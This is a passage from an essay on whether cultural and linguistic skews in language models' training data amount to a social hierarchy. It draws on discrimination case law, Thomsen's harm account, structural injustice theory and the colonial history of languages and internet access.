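Much of the disparity in *Griggs* came from North Carolina's schools. The state had long sent Black children to inferior segregated schools, and the Supreme Court recognised that this affected their test results. Duke Power didn't run those schools, and it even offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But its requirements turned a gap in schooling into a gap in jobs, without a good reason. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on the web as it is did not cause the shortage of Yoruba text, but its training turns that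 shortage into worse answers for Yoruba speakers.

A later case seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a non-profit argued that Texas had steered tax credits for low-cost housing towards mostly Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. The Supreme Court held five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows effects claims, but it also required claimants to point to a policy that caused the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" protects defendants "from being held liable for racial disparities they did not create" (quoted in Kim and Eisler).

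Developers could use this rule to argue in their defence that the web was unequal before they downloaded it. Whether the defence works depends on which disparity is at issue. Duke Power did not create the disparity in schooling, but it did create one in access to better jobs. By the same reasoning, a developer is responsible for the difference in the quality of its model's answers, even if it isn't responsible for the difference in the quantity of text. Duke Power would probably have won under a stricter reading of the rule, in which a policy that only passes on an existing disparity has not created it.

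British law is clearer on this point. An employer may discriminate indirectly, under the definition in the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others (Appellants) v Home Office (UK Border Agency) (Respondent)* (2017), if it applies the same "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone and this puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The Home Office required staff to pass a test for certain promotions. *The Supreme Court on Discrimination* (Dunn, 2017) recounts that Mr Essop led a group of 49 Black, minority-ethnic and older candidates, and that a 2010 Home Office report had found lower pass rates among such candidates. Nobody knew why their pass rates were lower.

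The court held that the candidates did not have to explain why the test put them at a disadvantage. They had to show that it did, and could use evidence of a correlation to do so, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office*. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court ruling simplifies indirect discrimination law* adds that the reason for the disadvantage need not be unlawful and may be outside the employer's control. The employer can still justify the test as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

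This matters for language models because researchers can often measure a skew without being able to explain it, as Tao and colleagues did with GPT-4o. A court that followed *Essop* would not reject a claim for lack of that explanation. The developer, who has the best access to the evidence, would have to justify the practice.

### Where the legal analogy strains

Discrimination law mostly concerns decisions about who gets things such as jobs, homes and loans. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, point out that the output of a generative model often doesn't correspond to any such decision. The ordinary rules apply when a company uses a model to pick candidates for interview, but a chatbot advising someone on whether to move back in with elderly parents isn't deciding who gets a job or loan.

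One can treat good answers as what the model distributes when the questions are factual, as in the calculation above, but not when they are about values. There is no agreed answer to how much adult children owe their parents, so a reply that differs from the average Jordanian view is not an error. Showing that the mismatch burdens Jordanian users would require evidence of something they lose or have to do because of it, and distance on a cultural map is not such evidence.

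Thomsen raises a deeper difficulty by imagining a program that diagnoses a dangerous disease, using gender and ethnicity because they make its predictions more accurate. The program helps everyone in an ordinary hospital, but under a murderous regime, officials kill the women and members of minorities whom it identifies as ill. Because its predictions are the same in both places, Thomsen suggests that the discrimination may lie in how people use the program. By the same reasoning, the burden of a cultural skew would often come from how people use a model rather than from the model itself. This reasoning is less persuasive for chatbots, because the company that trains a chatbot often also offers it to the public as an assistant.

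Another problem is deciding which traits should count. US employment law protects race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, but not language or culture as such. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions language, but it is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. A moral criterion need not copy these lists, but without some limit on which groups count, any group that a model serves less well, even people who dislike long answers, could complain of a hierarchy.

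The practice that causes a skew is also hard to identify. It might be the crawl, the filter, the tokenizer, the instructions to raters or some combination. Title VII partly solves this problem by letting claimants treat a decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated. A claimant could perhaps treat all of a model's training this way, but then it would be harder to say what the company should have done differently.

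Whether effects look unequal also depends on which groups are compared. The Oxford Human Rights Hub says the right comparison is with people who are the same in every respect except the protected characteristic. A Jordanian engineer and a Finnish engineer who both write to a chatbot in English may get equally accurate answers, while a Jordanian who writes only in Arabic gets worse ones. Comparing languages would then reveal a disparity that comparing nationalities among English users would miss.

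### Why software may be easier to test than people

Kim and Eisler defend the analogy against its critics, arguing that effects tests suit algorithms better than the human decisions lawyers designed them for. A manager may judge two identical CVs differently depending on mood or tiredness, but a program applies the same criteria every time. A chatbot's answers vary, but they come from a fixed distribution, so their averages stay stable. They cite a study in which language models' evaluations of about 361,000 CVs showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

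Investigators can also remove a feature from a program, or retrain it on more representative data, and measure the difference. Critics often object that neural networks are black boxes. Kim and Eisler reply that human thought is harder to inspect, and that a claimant needs only the inputs and outputs to show a disparity. If anything, they argue, opacity hurts the company, which must justify a practice it cannot explain.

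Supporters' best example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected for all of them, once in less than an hour. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his claims of unequal effects proceed against Workday, even though Workday supplied the software and was not the employer. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action and described the recommendation system as a "unified policy". The women who sued Wal-Mart had failed to show a common practice of that kind. Neither ruling settled whether the software discriminated.

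Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful cases to a lack of information. Rejected applicants often don't know that a program assessed them, and they can't see how it treated others. Kim and Eisler propose fictitious test applicants, compulsory reporting of outcomes by group, and audits by regulators. This problem is smaller for cultural skew because outsiders can already test a public chatbot with a list of questions, though they usually can't inspect the corpus or rerun the filters.

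Four case studies by Zollo and colleagues give reasons to be less optimistic, because they show that a model can look fair in a test and still discriminate in use. In one, checking that a model performed equally well across groups did not reveal that using it could lead to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic job candidates. They also found that results from single questions may not carry over to longer conversations, and that users can alter a model's behaviour by changing its settings. A company could therefore find a test that its model passes, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

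Kim and Eisler's argument works well for quality filters and CV screening, which do one thing that investigators can count. It is much weaker for open-ended conversation, because running a program again settles little if people disagree about which run matters.

### What researchers have measured

Cost is one of the easier burdens to measure. Many developers charge businesses by the token, and tokenizers split some scripts into many more pieces than others. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues compared translations of the same text and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Extra tokens also slow down answers and leave less room for the user's own material. OpenAI's newer tokenizer reduced the cost of Hindi, which showed that much of the extra cost had been avoidable, at least once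 that tokenizer existed.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians, and led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled who received suggestions. But the tasks were short, so the study can't show whether people's writing changes permanently or whether readers treat them differently.

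Kim and Eisler limit their argument to disparities that run in one direction and exclude cases where AI makes everyone more alike. The case of the Indian writers doesn't fit neatly into either category. Their prose became more like the Americans', so a measure of the difference between the groups might show an improvement, even though only the Indian writers adjusted.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) is the most direct attempt to count users' extra work. The researchers surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, about their challenges or concerns. Of the 385 whose answers fitted the researchers' categories, 51.9 per cent reported a cultural or linguistic problem. That included 29.0 per cent who said AI tools misunderstood their accent or language and 21.2 per cent who said the tools lacked cultural awareness. Slow loading or the need for a stronger connection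 affected 43.1 per cent, and 33.8 per cent complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources. Trouble with prompting or making themselves understood affected 14.0 per cent.

Users who reported problems with accuracy or sources were more likely to do the extra work of checking answers elsewhere than those who didn't report them (91.5 against 80.8 per cent). Those with connection problems checked slightly less often, perhaps because checking also needs a connection, though this difference could be due to chance. Cultural problems had no clear link to checking.

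The survey shows that these complaints are common among its respondents, but it can't establish a disparity. Oyemike and colleagues recruited people through advertisements and their own networks, and did not measure the time or money that users lost. They also had no comparison group in a richer country, and people in California complain about wrong answers too. The respondents were young and well educated, and most used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues infer that others in Kenya and Nigeria probably have more trouble, which is plausible, though some of those people may depend on AI much less.

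### Levelling down

Suppose the developer of the model with 90 and 63 per cent accuracy can't improve the weaker language. It could still satisfy the four-fifths rule by reducing accuracy in the stronger language to 78 per cent, because 63 / 78 is about 0.81. That would harm speakers of the stronger language without helping anyone. Philosophers call this kind of argument the levelling-down objection, and Derek Parfit made it famous as an argument against valuing equality for its own sake.

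Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, applies the levelling-down objection to a hospital program that distinguishes malignant tumours from benign ones. The program is right for 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients. If no one can raise the second figure, lowering the first would cause misdiagnoses without helping anyone, so Thomsen concludes that equal accuracy has no value in itself. Some egalitarians reply that levelling down does make things better in one respect, because it increases equality. He answers that they care about how well people's lives go overall, and that accuracy is a poor guide to this. Under a rule of equal accuracy, lowering a disadvantaged group's accuracy to a privileged group's level would count as an improvement just as much as the reverse.

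On Thomsen's account, indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad when and because it causes harm. If the hospital could improve the program for minority patients without making it worse for others, failing to do so harms the minority patients. If the available data allow no improvement, the unequal accuracy harms nobody in this way, although the program could still be harmful if patients would do better without it. Cases are difficult when one group can gain only at another's expense. A university with 100 places must reject all other applicants however it ranks them, so a different ranking seems only to change who is harmed.

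Thomsen replies that the same bad result hurts some people more than others, often because past discrimination has left them with fewer resources. Once people know about unequal treatment, members of the group may also feel humiliated or neglected, and others may take the treatment as evidence that the group matters less. Thomsen counts these reactions as further harms, while philosophers such as Benjamin Eidelson and Deborah Hellman think the treatment is wrong mainly because it is disrespectful or demeaning.

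The harm account handles the levelling-down problem well. It also explains why equal accuracy might not be enough. A wrong answer about a medicine is more dangerous to someone with no doctor nearby, so a model with equal error rates could still do more harm in rural Nigeria than in Helsinki.

Its weak point is the idea that the data allow no improvement. A company that never paid for Yoruba text can truthfully say that it has little. Thomsen partly answers this in his paper on the three lessons by comparing a program with the available alternatives. During development, an alternative is available if the developers could build it by deciding to. By that standard, a shortage that the company could afford to fix is no excuse. Nor is it enough for a chatbot to be better than no chatbot if the developer could have offered a better one.

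### Why a burden is not yet a ranking

A burden can be wrong because of the harm it does without amounting to a hierarchy. Most scissors suit right-handed people, and a shop could often stock left-handed pairs at little cost. Left-handers may therefore bear a small unjustified burden. But it hardly follows that right-handed people rank above them socially.

Thomsen observes that lowering diagnostic accuracy for majority patients would not reduce the harm to minority patients. Much of that harm therefore doesn't depend on how the two groups compare, whereas a hierarchy is a relation between groups. A person could suffer the same misdiagnoses in a society where nobody ranked above anybody else.

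Defenders of the effect criterion can answer by pointing to the last step of a disparate impact claim. If a company refuses to make a cheap fix for Swahili speakers that it would have made for German speakers, it appears to give Swahili speakers' interests less weight, as in Anderson's hierarchies of standing. It can do this without contempt for anyone, by considering only expected revenue.

This is a good answer, but accepting it means conceding part of the objection. The skew is now a hierarchy because the company gives unequal weight to people's interests, and the burden is evidence of that. A single burden is fairly weak evidence, as the scissors show, but the evidence is stronger if the same people lose in decision after decision. Unequal effects therefore seem insufficient for a hierarchy, even when they are unjustified. They are still a good reason to demand an explanation from the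 developer, whether or not anyone can prove a bad motive.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The exclusion case is a hierarchy under the effect criterion as long as the skew burdens B's speakers, because the belief that they matter less cannot justify leaving out usable text. But if the exclusion happened to do them no harm, for example because they all preferred to use the model in A's language, it would not count as a hierarchy under this criterion, even though it would still be an insult.

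In the crawl case, whether the skew counts as a hierarchy depends on what else the developer could have done. Under *Griggs* and *Essop*, the developer would have to justify using the web as found, even though it did not cause the shortage of B's text. Low cost is a legitimate aim, so this choice may be justified if better text for B would be very expensive or doesn't exist. If the developer could commission or license enough text for a small part of its budget, the skew counts as a hierarchy. Under a strict reading of *Inclusive Communities*, the developer would be excused either way.

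The filter case suits this criterion best. The filter is a single program, anyone with access can count how much of each community's text it discards, and the developer can try another filter on the same documents. If a filter that is fair to B's prose works equally well, the skew is a hierarchy under the effect criterion, but under the strict intent criterion it is one only if the choice of filter revealed a motive. If every alternative lets in much more low-quality text, the skew is not a hierarchy under either criterion.

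The free choice case is awkward for this view. As in the crawl case, B's members get a model that suits them less well, and under *Essop* an innocent reason for a disadvantage doesn't by itself defeat a claim. If the developer could easily correct the skew, the criterion seems to imply that two equally rich and free communities stand in a hierarchy because one of them prefers talking to writing. A defender can reply that the skew does B little harm, since B has the money to build its own model. But that reply makes the verdict depend on B's wealth and freedom rather than on the size of the skew.

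## The view that social structure decides the matter

Under the structural criterion, a group's position in society, including its wealth and freedom, decides whether a skew is a hierarchy. A skew counts as one if it comes from an unequal social order and helps to maintain it. The same skew can therefore be a hierarchy in a society where the badly served group is already poor and easy to ignore, but not in a society of equals. The idea owes most to Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago.

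### Sandy and the housing market

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) describes Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. Sandy has to move because a developer has bought her run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums. She wants to live nearer the mall because her bus journeys take more than three hours a day. A letting agent goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords do. She can't pay it, and she and her children may become homeless.

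Everyone Sandy dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. Hayek would presumably have called her situation a misfortune. Young calls it an injustice because its causes are social. Unlike a lightning strike, such harm is predictable. Anyone who knows an American city's housing market can expect it to leave some people without a decent home they can afford. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice*, a 2025 post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), adds that no one should face such insecurity in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that caused it.

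Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, habits and resources that people act with, and the physical results of earlier decisions, such as where planners put the motorways. These place people in positions relative to one another, such as tenant and landlord, and each position opens some options and closes others. People keep a structure going by acting sensibly within it. For example, many families move to the suburbs because they think the suburbs are safer and more comfortable than the city. Shops and good schools follow them, while the neighbourhoods they left lose money and get worse, which makes the families' original belief more accurate.

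Something similar could happen with languages. A Yoruba speaker who finds that chatbots, textbooks and job adverts are all better in English has a good reason to write in English and wrongs nobody by doing so. The same is true of a company that tests its model in English first because it sees mostly English on the web.

Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) quotes a formal definition from Young's later book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). A structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes enable others to dominate or to have a wide range of opportunities. The second half of this definition makes structural injustice a relation between groups as well as a burden on one of them, so the definition excludes the case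 of the scissors.

### Oppression by people and by institutions

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, distinguishes two sources of oppression in *Oppressions: Racial and Other* (2004). In agent oppression, a person or group with power misuses it to harm others. In structural oppression, the source is an institution, a law or a practice. Roughly, an institution oppresses the members of a group if two conditions hold. The first is that belonging to the group correlates, not by accident, with being disadvantaged in an unjust relation to others. The second is that the institution creates, perpetuates or reinforces that relation.

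In Haslanger's definition, "not by accident" means that the correlation holds because of how the society works, so a skew can be unintended and still meet this condition. Her definition also covers an institution that only perpetuates a relation that others created. A developer that did nothing to cause the shortage of Yoruba text could therefore still run an oppressive system.

In *What Is Structural Injustice?*, Browne and McKeown (2024) summarise Haslanger's later explanation of why people keep reproducing unjust practices. People are easier for others to understand when they do what is usual, the practices give some people the power to maintain them, and material conditions are hard to change. A start-up in Lagos that builds its first product in English might have all these reasons. Investors recognise English test scores, the big platforms work best with English, and the English text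 already exists.

### Pure, avoidable and deliberate

Maeve McKeown, a political theorist at the University of Groningen, thinks Young's account leaves out power. In her chapter of the book, she points out that a landlord can evict a tenant only because property law allows it and courts and police enforce it. Some people in a structure can change it far more easily than others, and she divides structural injustices into three types on that basis.

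A *pure* injustice is one that nobody intended or could foresee, and that nobody can remedy. An *avoidable* injustice is foreseeable, and some powerful agents could remedy it but don't. A *deliberate* injustice is one that powerful agents keep going because they benefit from it. McKeown classes Sandy's situation as avoidable, citing the sociologist Matthew Desmond on a legal aid programme in the South Bronx that prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases between 2005 and 2008. Her example of a deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which clothing multinationals help perpetuate by lobbying and setting lax standards for themselves.

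Most of the skew in today's language models looks avoidable. OpenAI's 2023 admission about GPT-4 shows that the problem is foreseeable, and the tokenizer that made Hindi text cheaper to process shows that a developer could remedy at least one part of it. Other parts are harder to classify. No company can produce decades of Yoruba journalism by itself, though governments, publishers and several companies could do a good deal together. McKeown doubts that pure cases exist, and her best candidate is climate change.

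It is harder to show that a skew is deliberate. A company that neglects Swahili saves money, but it gains nothing from giving Swahili speakers bad answers and would presumably serve them well if that cost nothing. The clothing companies, by contrast, profit from the workers' weakness. An AI company would be more like them if it lobbied against a public Swahili model so that its customers had no alternative. Showing this would take evidence of what the company did and why, which a questionnaire given to a chatbot could not provide.

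### Conditions that one can check

Young, Haslanger and McKeown were not writing tests for software, but their accounts suggest three conditions for calling a skew a hierarchy.

The *power condition* is that the people whom a model serves worse are mostly those who already have less money, influence or prestige. Researchers can check this by ranking communities on something independent of the model, such as income, and comparing the ranking with the quality of the answers. They should compare languages with similar numbers of speakers, since a language may have little text simply because few people speak it. In the study of health attitudes described earlier, the models were more accurate for well-connected countries and for people with more education and income, which supports the power condition. The results on values fit the condition less well. GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of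 Finland and Andorra, neither of which is a great power, and newer models relied on stereotypes for Japan, one of the world's largest economies.

The *replacement condition* is that the skew would survive if other people took every job involved. McKeown, drawing on the sociologist Margaret Archer, similarly argues that a landlord's power over tenants exists before any particular landlord and tenant meet, and that a new owner inherits it. The replacements have to be ordinary people with the same budgets and customers, because a company run by Yoruba philanthropists might well behave differently.

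Nobody can run this experiment on a whole industry, but comparing companies comes fairly close. The Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study leaned the same way as the American ones, although different people had built them. This somewhat supports the replacement condition, though the evidence would be stronger if developers didn't copy one another's methods and download many of the same web pages.

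The *feedback condition* is that the skew helps the existing order last. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of all new text is in a certain language, and that each year 5 per cent of its remaining writers switch to a larger language because AI tools work better in it. If the total amount of new text stays the same and nobody switches back, the language's share after t years is 10 × 0.95ᵗ per cent, or about 6 per cent after ten years and 3.6 per cent after twenty.

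A chance imbalance, by contrast, shrinks as new text is added. Suppose the language still makes up 10 per cent of new text, but a faulty download has left it with only 5 of the corpus's 100 units. Each year the developer adds 20 units of new text, 2 of them in this language. After ten years the language has 25 units out of 300, or 8.3 per cent, and its share keeps rising towards 10 per cent.

A single audit might not distinguish these cases. If the corpus in the switching example starts with 10 units of the language out of 100 and also grows by 20 units a year, the language's share after ten years is 8.4 per cent, almost the same as after the faulty download. Unlike the share after the faulty download, this one is falling, so one has to follow the figures over time.

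Even a fall in a language's share of new text doesn't show that AI tools caused it, because people also change languages for school or work. If 4 per cent of the language's writers would have switched each year without any AI, its share would have fallen from 10 to 6.6 per cent anyway. The AI tools would then account for less than one of the four percentage points lost.

The evidence for feedback is thin so far. In the experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, AI suggestions changed how Indian participants wrote, but nobody switched languages. To measure how often writers switch, researchers would have to follow them for years and compare those who have good tools in their own language with those who have poor ones.

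### How the idea reached AI research

The concept of structural injustice entered AI ethics mainly through work on race and gender, and a program used by American hospitals became a standard example. The program selected patients with complex needs for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

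Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, found that Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected and that removing the bias would raise this to 46.5 per cent. (Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, present these as percentages of all Black patients, which is a misreading.)

Himmelreich and Lim use the case to show how a structural explanation works. Spending on Black patients may be lower because doctors stereotype them, because they live farther from hospitals, or because they trust the medical system less. None of these explanations requires a racist engineer. Himmelreich and Lim also separate *triggering* causes, which started a disadvantage, from *maintaining* causes, which keep it going. In the United States, slavery and legal segregation triggered disadvantages that poverty and social norms now maintain. For a language, colonial schools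 might have triggered a shortage of text that today's advertising market maintains. The feedback condition concerns only maintaining causes.

The hospital program could also create a feedback loop. Patients who don't get extra care may run up smaller bills, and a new version of the program trained on those bills would underestimate their needs again.

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, trace such influences through the whole development of medical AI. Funding affects which diseases researchers work on. In the US, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research money per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Most of the American medical data used to train algorithms comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. A rich hospital can use the resulting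 system to assist its doctors, while a poor one may have to rely on the system alone, even if it works poorly. Lin and Chen conclude that AI and social injustice reinforce each other. Most of their examples are of society influencing AI, and they have much less evidence of AI influencing society.

Kasirzadeh warns that a fair output is not enough. She imagines Mandy, a badly paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. Under public pressure, the company offers cheap loans through an algorithm that meets a mathematical standard of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available but will probably sink into debt, because her rent is still too high. Similarly, a developer could make a model equally accurate in Yoruba and English while courts, universities and employers still required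 English. Society would still have a hierarchy of speakers even if the model no longer encoded one.

These three works deal mostly with inequality within one country, whereas a cultural skew concerns differences between countries. The concept of *coloniality* describes a worldwide hierarchy that such a skew could follow. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the word for the part of colonial rule that outlived the colonies. In *Coloniality of Power, Eurocentrism, and Latin America* (2000), he argued that the colonisers divided people into races and assigned each race its own kind of work, with paid work going mainly to whites. They also suppressed the knowledge of the peoples they ruled and treated European thought as the standard for everyone. In his view, this ranking of peoples and their knowledge survived independence.

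Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied this to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They look for colonial patterns in how the industry works, such as paying people in poorer countries low wages to label data, or testing products where legal protection is weak. They say, for example, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya. They offer the concept as an aid to foresight, and it is more useful for identifying where harm is likely than for proving that a particular model causes it.

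If Quijano is right, a student in Amman and a student in Helsinki belong to one social order, which would help to meet Kolodny's condition that people in a hierarchy share a society. The measured skew in values supports the theory only in part. Jordan, Libya and Ghana, the countries whose values are farthest from GPT-4o's, were all under European rule for part of the twentieth century. But Finland, the closest, never had an overseas empire and was under Swedish and then Russian rule until 1917. A follower of Quijano can reasonably reply that Eurocentrism favours European ways of thinking whatever a country's own colonial history. But if almost any European country would have fitted the theory, Finland's closeness does little to confirm it.

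### Whether it makes everything a hierarchy

Nearly everything people make in an unequal society reflects the inequality somehow. A football video game, for example, may have detailed stadiums for rich leagues and crude ones for poor leagues, and another studio with the same budget would probably have done the same. If following the order of wealth were enough to make a skew a hierarchy, the game would encode a hierarchy and the word would no longer be much use.

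The feedback condition excludes the game, because a badly drawn stadium doesn't keep a league poor, but it doesn't exclude weather forecasts. Forecasts are often less accurate in poor countries, which have fewer weather stations, and a bad forecast can cost farmers money that might have helped pay for better forecasting. A consistent defender of the criterion would have to say that the forecasting system also maintains a hierarchy. That may well be true, but most people don't use the word "hierarchy" that way.

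Jonathan Wolff suggests a narrower test in his chapter of the book on structural injustice. As Browne and McKeown summarise it, the test requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to think the harm unjust. Without such a reason, Wolff speaks only of structural harm, which is unfortunate but not unjust. His test answers much of the objection, but like the effect criterion, it requires judging how large the burden is and whether anything justifies it. The structural criterion therefore still depends partly on a judgement about effects.

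### Whether anything could refute it

Himmelreich and Lim report that sceptics regard structural injustice as a set of loose conjectures, perhaps with political motives, because people who allege it often name neither a culprit nor a mechanism. Some of the theory's supporters add to this worry. Jude Browne, for example, suggests that being untraceable could be a defining feature of structural injustice. If nobody can trace an injustice, it is hard to see how anybody could show that it isn't there.

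Himmelreich and Lim reply that structural explanations are common in the social sciences and can be tested. Researchers can measure, for example, how far patients live from a hospital. People often attribute Black Americans' distrust of medicine to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. But surveys found that too few Black Americans know about the study for it to explain the distrust directly. Browne's claim is also less damaging than it sounds, because economists can estimate what happens to rents when a city builds more flats, even though nobody can say which home buyer priced Sandy out.

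The three conditions could fail for language models too. The power condition would fail if poor communities got answers as good as those that rich communities of the same size get. If writers with bad AI tools kept using their own language as often as writers with good ones, that would be evidence against the feedback condition. Critics can fairly object, though, when defenders choose how to rank communities by power after seeing the results, switching from income to prestige, or from prestige to colonial history, when the skew doesn't fit. Researchers can avoid this by stating the ranking before they measure the skew.

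### Who would be responsible

Young argues that people can be responsible for changing a hierarchy even when nobody is to blame for it. She separates two ideas of responsibility. The *liability* model looks back for whoever caused a harm and blames them or makes them pay compensation, and finding the guilty usually clears everyone else. *Political responsibility* looks forward and belongs to everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process. They don't deserve blame merely for taking part, but they ought to join with others to change the process, and they have some freedom to decide how. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate responsibility without blame with someone who accidentally spills water on your laptop. That person has done nothing blameworthy but still ought to pay for the repair.

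This seems to make everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that people's responsibilities depend on their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, how much they benefit from it and their interest in changing it. A large developer would have more responsibility than most, since it chooses what to train on and profits from the result. A government could digitise its archives and release them in local languages.

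Young also gives a share of the responsibility to the victims, who often understand best what a remedy would do. It makes sense for Yoruba speakers to have a leading part in deciding what a better model would be like, though it would be perverse to tell them that they must solve the problem by writing more text.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli make the most serious criticisms in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They argue that more than one party can be to blame for the same harm. A factory owner may be liable for dangerous conditions, and so may the brands that demand ever lower prices from her. They also trace Sandy's predicament to bad political decisions, for example about how much to invest in social housing. Third, they object that if responsibility only looks forward, someone who could have helped but did nothing for twenty years owes no more than before. On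 that view, an AI company that had known about its skew since 2023 and ignored it would have the same responsibility as an equally powerful newcomer.

The objection about time is persuasive, but it is compatible with the structural criterion. Young never wanted to abolish blame, and says that banks that refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods deserve it. McKeown goes further, holding powerful agents morally responsible if they could relieve an injustice and fail to. On this view, a company with the money and knowledge to reduce a skew could be to blame for leaving it, while ordinary users would share only forward-looking responsibility. The two views differ mainly over how many people are to blame, which doesn't affect whether the skew is a hierarchy.

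### Verdicts on the four cases

In the exclusion case, the verdict depends on how widespread the contempt for B's speakers is. If they have low status throughout the society, new managers would probably share the prejudice, and the skew is a hierarchy as long as it also feeds back. But if B's speakers are rich and respected and the company happens to employ a few bigots, the skew follows no existing order and would disappear if the bigots left, so it is not a hierarchy under this criterion. That result is uncomfortable because the exclusion is obviously wrong. Haslanger avoids it by keeping agent oppression as a separate category, which suggests that the structural criterion shouldn't be the only one.

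On this view, whether the skew in the crawl case is a hierarchy depends on why A has more text. It is a hierarchy if A's members write more because they have better schools and connections, and if B's writers are giving up their language partly because AI works badly in it. It isn't if A is simply a larger community with the same wealth and standing. Applying this test requires knowledge of the society outside the company, whereas the effect test requires an estimate of what a better corpus would cost.

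In the filter case, the answer depends on why the designers used A's prose as their example of good writing. They may have chosen it because publishers, universities and examiners treat it as the standard. Another team would then probably have made the same choice, and the filter reproduces an existing ranking in the model. Whether the skew is a hierarchy then depends on feedback, for instance on whether B's writers adopt A's style because the model handles it better. If the designers used the first sample they found and could just as easily have picked B's, the skew is not a hierarchy, even though the filter discards just as much of B's text.

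The free choice case is not a hierarchy, because A and B are equals and there is no unequal order for the skew to follow. But if B's members began writing in A's language because the model worked better in it, and employers came to expect this, B's language might lose status over a generation. The skew would then help maintain an unequal order that it had helped create, even though nobody had wronged anyone at the start.

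## How unequal internet access and colonial languages shaped the training text

The structural criterion can't settle the crawl case until someone explains why community A has more text on the web than community B. For the real web, the usual explanation begins with colonial rule. Colonial governments taught and administered in European languages, so educated people learned to write in those languages, and publishers printed what such readers would buy. Rich countries then got online first, and developers trained their models on the text that had accumulated. This explanation is plausible, but some of its steps are much better supported than others.

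### From the schoolroom to the corpus

The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o described how colonial schools enforced English in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986). At his school in the 1950s, teachers caned pupils caught speaking Gikuyu, or made them wear a metal plate with words such as "I am stupid". One boy in his class failed the whole examination because he failed English, despite distinctions in every other subject, and he ended up as a helper on the buses.

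In colonial schools, France generally insisted on French from the first year, while Britain often used African languages for the youngest children and English after that. Most governments south of the Sahara kept the colonial language for administration and secondary schools after independence. UNESCO estimated in *If You Don't Understand, How Can You Learn?* (2016) that about 40 per cent of the world's people had no access to education in a language they speak or understand.

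Publishing is harder to measure because worldwide counts of books by language are poor. In much of Africa, schoolbooks make up most of the book market, so publishers have a strong reason to print in the language schools use.

In 2005 only about 15 per cent of people were online. The share passed a quarter in 2009 and a half in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model from which it developed the first ChatGPT, largely on web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, so roughly half of humanity had no chance to write any of them.

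The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, now counts 6.3 billion people online, or 76 per cent of the world's population. In high-income countries, 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries (ITU, 2026). ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives regional figures of 36 per cent in Africa, 70 per cent in the Arab States, 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific, and between 88 and 93 per cent in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States.

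Cost is now a bigger obstacle to internet access than lack of signal, since 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average national income per person in the median country, but 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. Subscribers in low-income countries use about a sixth as much mobile data as those in rich ones.

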